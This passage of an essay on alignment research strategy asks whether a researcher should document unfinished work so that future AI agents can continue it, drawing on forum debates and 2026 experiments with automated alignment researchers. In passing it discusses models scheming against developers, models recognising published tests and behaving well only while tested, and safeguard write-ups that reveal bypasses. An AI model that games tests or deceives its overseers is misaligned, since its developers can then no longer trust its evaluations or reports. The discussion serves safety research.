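| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The forecaster spent about a week on this and called the model highly uncertain. A commenter thought the model was wrong about task length, because researchers will need weeks to measure an AI system that works for weeks at a time, while much of alignment research can still use short tasks. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields. Even so, the order within safety research is close to that of Hobbhahn, who expects AI to take over much of the technical work on tests and monitoring before it can help much with threat modelling (working out how an AI system might cause harm).

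The common view that AI will automate theory last now looks partly wrong. In March 2026, Africa tentatively estimated that well-defined mathematical and theoretical work would lag behind experimental machine learning by about 6 to 12 months. The best models were then solving about half of the very hard problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the fourth and hardest tier.

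OpenAI also reported that the model had helped solve long-open problems in mathematics. Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. Mathematical work like this is much closer to theoretical alignment research than training a small model is.

The forecast gives alignment theory the lowest score for feedback, 1.38 out of 10. That is reasonable for arguments about what counts as deception, but a computer can check a proof. If the proofs in alignment theory had the same feedback score as training efficiency, 9.12, their total score would rise from 4.04 to about 6.3, moving them from last place to third, ahead of every other kind of safety research. By Carlsmith's definition, these proofs are not conceptual research, because formal methods can check them.

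*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* rated earlier safety papers and found that none of the theory papers depended on a frontier model. Theorists could therefore work for years without waiting for better AI to study. Now that AI can write proofs, waiting a few months could save them a lot of work.

Deciding what to prove remains the hard part. A researcher who spends the year proving a theorem that is already precisely stated is probably doing work that AI could do now. But Roytburg and Shi point out that researchers have no agreed definition even of "scheming", which roughly means a model secretly working against its developers. Someone who finds a good definition today can give it to an AI system and perhaps have the theorem soon afterwards.

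Ruth chose monitoring because she thought mathematical guarantees would come too late. That reason is much weaker if AI can find proofs much faster than people. But before AI could prove that a model doesn't deceive anyone, she would have to define what that means in terms that apply to a real model.

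## Unfinished research agendas as guidance for later AI

Ruth may have fewer than 2,000 working hours left before AI automates her research. She is unlikely to prove in that time that a model won't deceive anyone, and she might not even finish the definition of deception that such a proof needs. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Nesov, 2025) argues that unfinished work of this kind can still be valuable, because AI may be able to continue from wherever she stops.

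### Nesov's argument

The argument has roughly four steps:

1. AI systems will continue some of the alignment research that people began, first as assistants and later on their own.
2. Which lines of research they continue depends partly on which ones are legible by then, meaning that somebody has described them well enough to point an AI system at them.
3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI to advance it, and the better they can judge whether to.
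4. So partial progress is worth making now, even on problems that people alone couldn't solve for decades.

Nesov was thinking mainly of decision theory and agent foundations, the theory of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. He contrasted these with interpretability and AI control, which could more plausibly be useful soon. If nobody develops the slower agendas at all, people will have to rely more on AI's judgement about what to study.

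Nesov meant his argument for slow theoretical work to hold even if only two years remain, so it doesn't depend on AI taking longer to arrive than people expect. It does assume that AI will be good enough to continue the work but wouldn't have chosen the same problem and made the same early progress without notes. One commenter asked about ideas so ambitious that only a superintelligence could complete them. For those, a few years of human progress might make almost no difference.

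### The exchange with Demski

Nesov first made the point in a comment on a list of priorities by Abram Demski, an alignment theorist. Demski wanted researchers to develop a safer kind of AI that the leading companies could switch to, so that they would give up less by taking warning signs seriously. The options ranged from slightly modifying today's models to building on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when it can't describe the world exactly. Nesov commented that even hopelessly incomplete research could later prompt a capable AI system to work on such approaches.

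Demski replied that this made less sense for research meant to change what happens during the critical period. If a company finds signs that its best model is scheming, it could switch quite soon to a safer alternative that is almost ready and has some support from the safety community. If there are only a few ideas for an alternative, the company might have to ask the suspect model to develop them.

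Nesov thought the difference was smaller than it looked. With AI's help, an idea could become ready much faster than it would with humans working alone. Even an idea that theorists consider ready is far from the theory and software that could replace an enormous modern model, so on a two-year timeline Demski's alternative would need AI's help too.

He also said such notes could matter if people are still in control of AI, or if roughly aligned AI systems with the right incentives are trying to help. A superintelligence with settled goals would no longer change course because of the research culture that preceded it. Ruth's notes therefore have to reach an AI system that is capable enough to use them but that people can still direct.

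### What this asks Ruth to write

Nesov argues for doing more research, but AI can only continue what somebody has written down. Kabir Kumar, another commenter, suggested that a more accurate title would describe the value of long-horizon research under short timelines as "prompting future AIs".

Researchers normally write up a project when they finish it, but Ruth doesn't expect to finish this one, so she has reason to write as she goes. If she plans to think about deception for 190 hours and write for the last ten, and she changes jobs after 150 hours, the field gets nothing. If she instead stops to write for an hour after every 19 hours of thinking, the field loses very little.

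Her notes wouldn't have to contain an answer. They could explain that she rejected "saying something false" as a definition because it includes honest mistakes, and "saying something it believes to be false" because a model can mislead people with true statements. She could add ten short transcripts that a good definition should classify correctly. An AI system that read the notes would learn what she wanted, which two obvious definitions fail, and how to test a third.

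In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn recommends more finished proposals. He imagines something like Anthropic's list of safety ideas for its research fellows, but carried out by the first sufficiently capable AI system. He thinks simply asking AI to "do alignment research" is a bad plan, partly because the request is so underspecified.

Suppose Ruth spends 100 hours writing 20 proposals instead of doing a project herself. If each one tests a different way of choosing questions for her probe, 20 agents can start at once. But if each project depends on the result of the one before, only the first proposal is ready and the other 19 are guesses. That is why Hobbhahn thinks proposals suit parallel work better. For sequential work, such as finding a definition, Ruth would probably do better to write one agenda and explain her reasons, so that AI can choose the next step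 after seeing the last result.

Hobbhahn also expects entirely new approaches to be hard to specify in advance. For interpretability, he thinks the main way to prepare is to get extremely clear about how to evaluate a new approach, which people have struggled to do for years. Ruth's ten transcripts would be a small contribution to that.

### A tenfold discount

In a comment on Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël said he thought short timelines probably make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. He accepted that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher, but he asked how much better. With months or a few years left, deep theory takes time away from work on governance or the safety of existing systems. He also feared that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas.

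The factor of ten is a guess, but even if it is right, its effect depends on how much work remains. Suppose a theorist's unfinished agenda would be worth 2,000 hours of ordinary safety research if people had decades to complete it. The discount reduces that to 200 hours. She shouldn't spend her last 1,500 hours developing such an agenda, but if she has already worked one out and needs only 20 hours to write it down, she should start this week. Charbel-Raphaël's objection is therefore much stronger against starting new theory than against documenting old theory.

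He also suspected motivated reasoning, because people who have worked on theory for years naturally look for reasons to think it still matters. That is a good reason to distrust a theorist's estimate of her agenda's value. But people who work on current models have a similar motive to believe in a large discount, so we can't work out the right discount from the suspicion alone.

### Who will direct the AI researchers

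Somebody also has to decide to use AI on an agenda. Jurkovic expected that to be the leaders of AI companies, or AI agents they had delegated the decision to. If the leaders don't respect a line of research, their agents are unlikely to pursue it, and "all the work will likely have been for nothing". He concluded that researchers should concentrate on being credible and getting wide agreement about how their work would help. He saw some hope that agents would on their own recognise the value of an unpopular agenda and persuade the leaders.

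John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought Jurkovic had the wrong decision-makers in mind. He argued that no company was far ahead of the others or held its best models back for long. If even one kept selling access, outsiders could use nearly the best models for whatever work they liked. He therefore thought researchers should learn to use automated researchers well instead of trying to convince managers.

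Lucas Teixeira replied that the companies have far more computing power than outsiders, and would keep a larger share of it for themselves once AI could do research. Outsiders might then finish their agendas faster than today but still too late. Wentworth doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power, and thought developers would still find it profitable to sell their models.

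Thane Ruthenis could imagine AI companies no longer selling their best models to the general public. Releasing a model that is extremely useful for cyberwarfare might bring lawsuits and political pressure, and a company might earn more by using a very capable model than by selling it. Companies might also sell their best models only to large, vetted customers. He also said that a three-month gap would matter more if progress accelerated, because models three months apart could differ as much as GPT-2 and GPT-4.

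Events in 2026 supported both sides. In April, Anthropic gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, as Epoch AI (2026) recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*. This closely matched what Ruthenis had described. But in June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the general release of a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Most outsiders had waited about two months, as Wentworth would have expected.

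Companies have also let some outsiders use models that the public can't. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a startup used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a long-open conjecture. Ruthenis had hoped that a friendly organisation would get this sort of early access and share it with trusted alignment researchers.

A two-month wait would take up about 250 of the 1,500 hours Ruth might have left if progress is very fast, which is a nuisance but wouldn't make her agenda worthless. Computing power could be a bigger problem, depending on the project. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine AI agents on an alignment problem for five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and made their code public. A small grant could pay for that. A thousand such teams would cost $18 million,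 which is affordable for a large company but not for an independent researcher.

Readers of *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* had a similar disagreement. One thought that people who want to automate safety research might do best to join a company, because they need frontier models and a lot of computing power. Another, who was raising money for an outside organisation, replied that outsiders get new models early enough. This reader thought the main bottleneck was the software needed to use them, which could take over two years to set up.

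Ruth could therefore direct AI herself on a modest project. If her agenda needs a company's resources, her notes have to convince a manager as well as instruct an AI system. An AI system could work from the ten transcripts and the rejected definitions, but the manager would also want to know why the company should use its computing power to work on a definition of deception.

### If the AI isn't trustworthy

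Another commenter, Kajus, pointed out that the argument depends on being able to trust the AI that continues the research. Kumar thought the argument wrongly assumed that AI capable of helping so much would do little on its own initiative. Someone replied that this combination was possible, since current models had it. That was a reasonable answer in April 2025, but AI agents now run research projects for days.

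A commenter called Haiku rejected the whole argument as a way for researchers to feel better about what they were already doing. Haiku expected the AI assistants to be misaligned and safety research to fall further behind, and thought only governance could prevent a catastrophe. If Haiku is right, it hardly matters whether Ruth writes notes or does research.

Less extreme distrust of AI's judgement or intentions gives people more reason to choose its research problems themselves, and they need agendas to do that. But an agenda doesn't make AI work honestly on the problem they choose, and Nesov's argument is mainly about theory, where bad work is hardest to notice.

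One commenter concluded that the most important things to hand over are a way to verify an approach and information about whether it will ultimately work. They also thought people might be better suited than AI to some subjects, such as how to hide things from AI. David Manheim, who had argued in 2023 for more documentation, thought AI could still help with those subjects but would have to meet a higher standard.

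### Vague directions and specific ideas

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether AI agents do better when people choose where they start. Wen and colleagues studied weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People may face this problem when they train AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker model, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97.

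In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents received no directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and made slower progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

The directions may have helped only because they differed from one another. Wen and colleagues didn't try randomly chosen directions, and the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had given the agents only the ideas they believed in, the agents might have done worse.

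More detailed guidance worked less well in preliminary tests. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had produced beforehand. Many of those ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and the agents had less freedom to change course after early failures. This is a reason to be cautious about writing hundreds of proposals in advance, although proposals from experienced people might be better than Claude's.

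In the study where agents reduced ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues gave the agents one human idea per run in 30 runs. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only after a fair try. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

Chen and colleagues also used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests, to test whether a variety of human ideas helps. In seven teams of five agents, each agent received a different human idea; in another seven, all five shared one idea; and in the last seven, they had none. The teams with five ideas tried a wider range of methods at first, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams with no human ideas finished highest on average, though the differences were within the margin of error.

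The human ideas may have added little because every team read the same survey of published research. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method shared a core mechanism, training the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure. An idea is more likely to change what an AI researcher pursues if the published literature doesn't already suggest it.

*Pando* (2026) describes a smaller case in interpretability. An AI research agent received 22 human inputs in 25.5 hours, and none of them pointed to any of its nine breakthroughs. When the researchers encouraged it to try a technique it had considered and put aside, the technique didn't help. But after the agent had spent almost four hours on small adjustments, a suggestion to try radical approaches got it making progress again, and it came up with the successful approach itself.

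### How much detail an agenda needs

A finished procedure can help much more than a general direction. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields, varying how much guidance the agents received while keeping the goal, data and scoring the same.

| Guidance | Average score | GPT-5.6 Sol, highest setting | Claude Opus 5 |
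|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Kind of method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| None | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |

Naming the method raised the average by only 2.5 points, while giving the full procedure added another 21.8. The projects had known solutions, so the procedures were known to work. Ruth can write such a procedure for something she has already done, such as building a balanced dataset. For an unsolved problem, she can offer little more than a direction, and a full procedure might commit the agent to a method that fails.

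### What AI chooses when nobody directs it

In all of these experiments, people had already chosen the goal. Nesov's argument is also about which goals AI will pursue, and the evidence on that question is less direct.

AI agents seem to favour whatever is most prominent in the literature. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to reduce power-seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In one run on sycophancy, the agents worked without the survey of published research and closed 20.7% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 29.4% when they had the survey. This supports the second step of Nesov's argument, since agents may pay little attention to an agenda that hardly anyone has written about.

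Fixing this may not require a human agenda. Chen and colleagues ran a version in which an AI judge rejected any method it rated too predictable. The best result on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, while the best result on power-seeking stayed at 41%. In a separate audit, though, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy and much better on power-seeking.

Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, looked at which parts of a human research idea AI would come up with by itself. They took 152 machine-learning papers and gave an agent the earlier papers that each had drawn on, along with a general research direction. They then checked its ideas against the published paper. Even the agent's closest idea for each paper fully matched only some of the points on their checklist:

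| Part of the human idea | Points fully matched |
|---|---|
| Problem | 42% |
| Gap in earlier research | 16% |
| Motivation | 12% |
| Method | 12% |

About 78% of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had received. Si and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that the papers wouldn't be in its training data, and newer models may do better. An idea can also differ from the published one and be just as good. But if Ruth wants AI to pursue her particular idea, she should spend more of her page on the gap and her reasons than on the general problem.

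People could instead steer AI while it works. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) suggests that light human guidance could narrow the gap between agents and human researchers in open-ended work, but that relying on it would limit how far such research can scale. A written agenda partly avoids this limit, because thousands of agents can read it even when its author is unavailable.

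### A record of one researcher's taste

The nearest thing to a test of an agenda rationale is a robotics study, *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). They interviewed a researcher and turned the researcher's values, opinions and ways of reasoning into a database called kkanbu. AI agents then researched how a simulated four-legged robot can avoid obstacles, either consulting kkanbu whenever they had to choose a research direction or deciding for themselves.

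The best robot controller trained by agents without kkanbu scored 91.0, while the best trained by agents with it scored 88.5. But kkanbu changed what the agents tried. The researcher was interested in methods that adjust a robot's behaviour after training. Agents with kkanbu tried such methods in five experiments, while agents without it never did in 34. One of the five experiments added a filter that slowed or redirected the robot before a collision. The filter raised an existing controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest in the study, although Zhang and colleagues had picked the best of five settings using the same test.

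The agents with kkanbu also passed lessons between projects. Without kkanbu, agents on seven of the eleven lines of research separately discovered the same flaw in the demonstrations they were learning from.

A different person supervised each version, so some of these differences may have come from the supervisors. Both versions also had instructions that already reflected much of the researcher's taste, which could have hidden some of kkanbu's effect. Some of the ideas kkanbu favoured became the failures that used the most resources, and its hypotheses were right no more often than the other agents'. If Ruth writes down why she chose monitoring, the most likely benefit is that AI will try ideas of hers that it would otherwise have ignored, though some of those ideas will be wrong.

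## How a record of past work can mislead

AI systems that read Ruth's notes may also believe them when they shouldn't. Thousands of agents could abandon a good idea because of her page on the probe, or they could all work on monitoring because she argued for it well.

### When the attempt was at fault

Suppose researchers give an idea a 30% chance of being sound, and unsound ideas always fail. A competent team, which fails with 20% of sound ideas, tries it and fails. Out of 100 such ideas, the team would fail with 6 of the 30 sound ones and all 70 unsound ones, so the chance that this idea is sound drops to 6 in 76, or about 8%. A weak team that fails with 70% of sound ideas would fail with 21 of the sound ones and all 70 unsound ones, so its failure lowers the chance only to 21 in 91, or about 23%.

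This difference can change what a reader should do. Suppose a retry by a competent team would use resources worth five hours of a researcher's time, and a success would be worth 50 hours. If the weak team was the one that failed, the retry has an 18% chance of success and an expected value of about nine hours, so it is worth doing. If the competent team failed, the chance drops to 6% and the expected value to about three hours, which is less than the retry would use. A reader who knows only that somebody tried the idea and failed can't tell which case applies. This is why Scher wanted his registry to have a bar for competence.

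Five independent failures by weak teams would lower the chance to about 7%, slightly lower than one failure by a competent team would. But five copies of the same AI model may all make the same mistake, and then their failures are little more evidence than one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues more generally that AI agents' errors are probably more correlated than those of human researchers, because the agents share weights, training and data. Someone who treats their results as independent can become badly overconfident even if each result, taken alone, is correct.

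A record should therefore include the hours spent and signs of how well the researcher did the work, such as the range of settings tried and whether anyone else checked the code. It also helps to include a test with a known answer. If Ruth had used the same code to detect something easy, such as the language of a question, and it had worked, readers could rule out many bugs, though not the flaw in her dataset. She should also say what she believed at the start. If she gave the idea a 50% chance, her current estimate of 40% implies that a sound idea would have failed about two times in three under the same conditions. A reader who thinks her experiments would have failed whether or not the idea was sound should stay at 50%.

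Wen and colleagues published a good short note of this kind. They tried one of their agents' best methods for weak-to-strong supervision on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system, and it improved the result by only half a point, which could be noise. The method relies on how strongly a model prefers one answer to another, and the preferences they measured were too weak to be useful. They suspected the problem was their own execution, because they had made the model choose A or B immediately and hadn't tried letting it reason first. Readers therefore know what to try next and have little reason to give up on the method.

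Researchers aren't neutral judges of their own failures. If Ruth blames her dataset, she can keep believing in the idea she spent four months on. Wang's curator worked from the code and output, partly so that it wouldn't rely on the first agent's account of how close it had come to succeeding. The curator also had to choose the cause of the failure from a fixed list that included the implementation and the method. Ruth could have an AI agent make the same choice from her logs before it reads her opinion, and then publish the agent's answer alongside her own.

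### When the obstacle has gone

Even a competent failure may hold only for the models, data or computing power of its day. How long it remains a useful warning depends on what went wrong. Only the dataset in these examples comes from Ruth's actual project:

| What stopped the attempt | How long the warning lasts |
|---|---|
| A counterexample disproved the claim | For good |
| The dataset mixed up lying with medicine | As long as anyone uses that dataset |
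| The model was too weak to know whether its answers were true | Until a more capable model is available |
| The experiment needed too much computing power | Until somebody can afford it |
| The researcher ran out of time | It was hardly a warning to begin with |

An idea can also fail alone but work when combined with another. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that kept a change only if it improved on the best version so far. Under this rule, the agent could never combine two ideas that had failed separately but might have succeeded together.

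A record is less likely to mislead if it includes the scope of each finding. In Wang's experiments with wave equations, one record gave a range of settings that kept simulations of smooth waves accurate. For waves with a steep front, those settings were about 13 orders of magnitude too weak. Another record included this limit, and an agent working on a steep front cited that limit when rejecting the smooth-wave settings. The curator also had to classify each failure as local, limited to certain conditions, or general.

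Liu and colleagues saw the same records of past work help an older model and hold back a newer one on two tasks. They suggest tagging each failure with the class of model that produced it, so that stronger models can discount it, though they leave this for later work. Tags would be easy to add, but an agent reading one would still have to work out whether the earlier model failed because it was weak or because the idea was bad.

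A condition for trying again would be more useful. Ruth might write that her probe is worth retrying on any model that gets at least 90% of her questions right when told to be honest. An agent inclined to ignore a warning because circumstances have changed could then check that condition.

### Reasons that are too tidy

Charbel-Raphaël feared in his reply to Nesov that a flawed agenda could entrench bad ideas. He suggested giving AI systems less but better guidance, perhaps about methods or how to verify results.

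A researcher can also make an agenda look better founded than it was. Ruth remembers choosing monitoring because she expected mathematical proofs to come too late. Suppose she actually chose it because her first employer already had the code, spent only two weeks reading about proofs, and thought of her argument a year later, when a funder asked about her choice. The argument may still be right, but an AI system that read her account would wrongly conclude that an expert had studied proofs closely before rejecting them.

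Papers often have the same fault, because authors leave out the wrong turns and present the work as if it led directly to the result. Liu and colleagues call what is lost this way the "Storytelling Tax". Their Live Research Manager keeps a researcher's original reason for a direction, along with the reason for any change. They also propose automatically checking whether a record contains any dead ends, since a record without them may have been cleaned up. For her older work, Ruth can check her emails and grant proposals, and say which reasons she held at the time and which she found later.

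### When everyone makes the same bet

Scher worried that if researchers could see what everyone else was doing, they would anchor on it and make more correlated bets. He also thought their bets might become less correlated, because they wouldn't all have to try the same bad idea to learn that it was bad.

There is some evidence for both. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) had teams of five AI agents, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, design ten pieces of software. Some teams received material from an earlier team that had worked on the same problem. Another copy of the model then read each team's discussions and counted how many of the main design choices the team had considered.

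One task was a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send. Teams without any extra material almost always built the standard design and considered only 3% of the choices. On the other nine tasks, such teams considered between 28% and 54%. The extra material changed these figures by the following number of percentage points:

| Material the team received | Rate limiter | Average of the other nine tasks |
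|---|---|---|
| Rejected alternatives | +67 | 0 |
| Full transcript | +56 | −11 |
| An unrelated document | +36 | +2 |
| Finished code | +33 | −8 |
| List of choices, with reasons | +18 | 0 |
| Polished design document | +16 | −7 |

Almost anything helped the agents break a habit they shared. But when they were already considering several options, transcripts and finished code narrowed their search on all nine tasks, though on some tasks the effect was small enough to be chance. Lists of rejected alternatives did little harm, which is encouraging for Ruth's page on the probe because it is mostly about what went wrong. Her plan for a second attempt, however, is closer to a design document.

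Vigraham recommends first running a trial without any record, and withholding related material if the agents already consider more than about 30% of the choices. The evidence for this rule comes mostly from one task, the rate limiter. The correlation between how much teams considered on their own and how much the best material added was −0.82 across all ten tasks, but it falls to about −0.2 without the rate limiter. Some teams may also have discussed fewer choices because the earlier team had already settled them. Vigraham didn't measure whether the software was any better.

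AI systems also stay close to the published papers they are given. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI systems sets of five papers and collected 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas. On a measure of difference in meaning, the ideas were 0.322 away from their starting papers, while later human papers that cited at least one of those papers were 0.410 away. The ideas were also 7.5% less spread out than human papers in the same area. Human authors sometimes cite a paper for a minor point, which may explain part of the difference in distance.

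One system prompted its agents to propose something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were 0.382 away from the starting papers, almost as far as the human ones, but they were the most tightly clustered of any system's, since the agents had moved away from the papers in much the same direction. Judging ideas one at a time can't reveal this problem because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, a thousand ideas can each look new and still follow a handful of templates.

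Convergence isn't always bad. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes two agents that began with different experiments and ended up using the same underlying model, apparently because they shared a leaderboard. That model was performing best, so they may have been right to switch.

If agents tend to start where people started, as the two agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* did, a record of failures might also be the best way to get them to start in different places. If the human authors had given up their first approaches for good reasons, a page explaining why could have saved the agents from repeating those approaches. These are only two cases, but they suggest that AI researchers may well repeat some of Ruth's mistakes.

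### Agents that work without the record

Wang's rule is that agents must accept or reject each record and give a reason. This makes them consider whether the record applies, and people can read their reasons afterwards. But Wang didn't test the same records without the rule, so nobody knows how much it helped. An agent can also invent a plausible reason for something it was going to do anyway.

A stronger check is to have some agents work without the record. Suppose Ruth has five agents and gives her page to four of them. The fifth wastes some time if the page is right, but it has the best chance of discovering an error. She could also ask every agent to write down its own ideas before reading her page, which would take little time.

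In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) tested a related method after finding that an agent tends to spend a long run refining the kind of solution it found early on. Eight runs of the same agent on one programming problem finished with scores between 68 and 100, and extra compute didn't close the gaps. In their method, the agent periodically split into four copies that kept all the files but not the conversation that had produced them. Each copy worked separately for a while, and the most successful one continued.

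Across 13 tasks, this method scored an average of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a single long run on the same budget scored 0.47 and the best of four shorter runs scored 0.54. Cai and colleagues also tested the two parts separately on 11 of the tasks:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single run | 0.45 |
| Clearing the conversation | 0.55 |
| Splitting into copies | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.71 |

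So some agents might do better with Ruth's code and data but without her account of what to do next. This seems to conflict with Vigraham's finding that finished code narrows a search. But the tasks were different, and Cai and colleagues' agents could use a score to tell when the old code had stopped improving. The method also needs a score to pick the best copy, and Ruth has no score for a definition of deception.

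Withholding the record doesn't guarantee a variety of ideas, because copies of the same model have similar tendencies. Wen and colleagues' agents, for example, soon settled on similar ideas unless each one started in a different direction.

Suggesting other directions may not be enough during a long project. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* was given several in its brief but kept returning to the kinds of change that had recently worked. The paper recommends reserving some of the budget for long shots, letting agents go back to earlier versions, and regularly checking how varied the work is. People would still have to decide how much variety is enough, which *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* counts among the judgements hardest to supervise.

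### Records that are dangerous to publish

Some records are dangerous because they are accurate. A page on why a safeguard failed may also explain how to get around it. Publishing a test can spoil it, because future models may train on the page, learn to recognise the test, and behave well only while being tested. Small details can also reveal a test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of an AI agent that puts the word "scheming" in a test file's name, where the model under test might see it.

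Ruth can limit a record like this to people who need it, such as colleagues working on the same safeguard and the company that uses it. But if her page could save 20 teams from the same mistake and she shows it to only four, it may lose 80% of its value. Fewer people will check it for errors, and somebody has to decide whom to trust. Independent researchers with few connections are likely to miss out. Liu and colleagues also say their system can't yet control who sees which parts of a project's history, so Ruth would have to store dangerous entries separately.

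A record can also reveal dangerous information by leaving it out. Scher noticed that if a registry covered the whole field except for a few dangerous topics, a novice could find those topics by looking for the gaps. He thought this argument was too broad, because it would count against any clear overview of the field. He also pointed out that a researcher who registered an experiment and then published nothing might reveal that the result was dangerous. Ruth doesn't have that problem with old projects she never announced. If she isn't sure whether a page is safe, she should ask a colleague before posting it, since she can publish it later but may not be able to withdraw it.

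## How the best split depends on timelines

Ruth has about 750 working hours left if AI takes over her research next summer, and about 4,500 if it takes three years. In a simple model, she should spend nearly the same number of hours writing up past work in either case, so writing should take a larger share of her time if timelines are short.

### A model with made-up numbers

Suppose AI takes over all of Ruth's research on a single known date, *T* years from now. Until then she works 1,500 hours a year and divides them between new research and documentation.

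A researcher's results are useful from the day she gets them until AI would have produced them anyway. If AI takes over alignment research at time *T* and needs a further *d* years to redo her work, an hour of research at time *t* yields *T* − *t* + *d* units, where one unit is the benefit of having an hour's worth of her results for a year. For example, if *T* is one year and *d* is half a year, an hour of research today yields 1.5 units and an hour on the last day yields 0.5.

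Documentation becomes useful only at the handoff, when AI starts to use it. Writing for *H* hours yields *B*(1 − exp(−*H*/*c*)) units of value, where *B* is the value of a complete record and *c* controls how quickly the value of further writing falls. If *B* is 400 units and *c* is 200 hours, the first hour of writing yields about 2 units, the 200th about 0.74 and the 400th about 0.27. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

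Suppose first that Ruth spreads her writing evenly over the period. An average hour of research yields *T*/2 + *d* units, so she should keep writing until another hour of writing yields no more than that. The best amount is *H* = *c* ln((*B*/*c*)/(*T*/2 + *d*)) hours, or zero if this is negative. With one year left, an average hour of research yields 1 unit, and the formula gives 200 × ln 2, or about 139 hours.

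But she can do better than spreading it evenly by doing her research first and writing last. Research is worth less the later she does it, while a record is worth the same to AI whether she finishes it a year or a day before the handoff. If she writes for the final *H* hours, she stops research *H*/1,500 years before the handoff, when another hour of research would yield 0.5 + *H*/1,500 units. The best *H* makes this equal to the yield of the last hour of writing, 2 exp(−*H*/200). This happens at about 225 hours, where both yields are about 0.65 units.

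| Time until automation | Working hours left | Best amount if spread evenly | Best amount if written last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 750 | 196 hours (26%) | 225 hours (30%) |
| 1 year | 1,500 | 139 hours (9%) | 225 hours (15%) |
| 2 years | 3,000 | 58 hours (2%) | 225 hours (7.5%) |
| 3 years | 4,500 | None | 225 hours (5%) |

*T* drops out of the second calculation because Ruth gives up only the research she would have done in the final eight weeks, and that research is worth the same whether four months or nearly three years came before it. When she should start writing still depends on timelines. If she has six months, she should start in about four months, and if she has three years, she can wait until 2029. If she has less than eight weeks, she should write full-time.

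Doing the writing last adds about 141 units to what she would achieve by research alone. That is a 25% improvement if she has six months, 9% if she has a year, and under 2% if she has three years. So a researcher with long timelines loses little by skipping the writing. She also doesn't need to choose exactly the right number of writing hours, because 100 hours would give her roughly three-quarters of the gain.

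### When nobody knows the date

Ruth won't know when she has only eight weeks left before AI automates her research. If she puts off writing up her past work until the last weeks and automation comes earlier than she expects, she won't have written up any of it.

Suppose automation will come in either six months or a year, and she won't know which until six months have passed. Just before then, she could spend a first hour on writing. If automation comes at six months, she gains 2 units from the record and loses 0.5 from research, so she is 1.5 units better off than if she had written nothing. If it comes at a year, she has given up an hour of research worth 1 unit but has an hour less writing to do at the end, which frees an hour for research worth 0.65, so she is 0.35 units worse off. The early hour is therefore worthwhile if the chance of automation at six months is above 19%.

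If the two dates are equally likely, her best plan is to write for about 123 hours before the six-month mark and, if she gets the extra time, another 124 hours at the end. She would spend a little more time writing in total than if she had known the date.

The answer changes if the later date is three years away instead of one. An hour of research at the six-month mark is then worth 3 units if AI comes late, so writing too early loses her 2.35 units instead of 0.35. She should write early only if the chance of the six-month date is above 61%. At even odds, the best plan is to do research and accept a 50% chance of leaving no record.

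She might also get no clues about when AI will take over her work. Suppose the chance that it does so in the next month stays the same however long she has already waited, and the average wait is a year. Research then never becomes less valuable, because she always expects another year. Waiting to write gains her nothing and risks losing the record, so she should write immediately or not at all. The best amount of writing is about 58 hours. It rises to 139 hours if the average wait is six months and falls to zero if the average wait is 18 months or more.

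So timelines matter little to the amount only if Ruth can tell in advance when AI will be able to do her job. If she gets no warning, they matter a great deal, and the best amount is smaller. Her situation is probably in between, since new models and reports about them will give her some idea of how close AI is to that point.

### Forgetting and human readers

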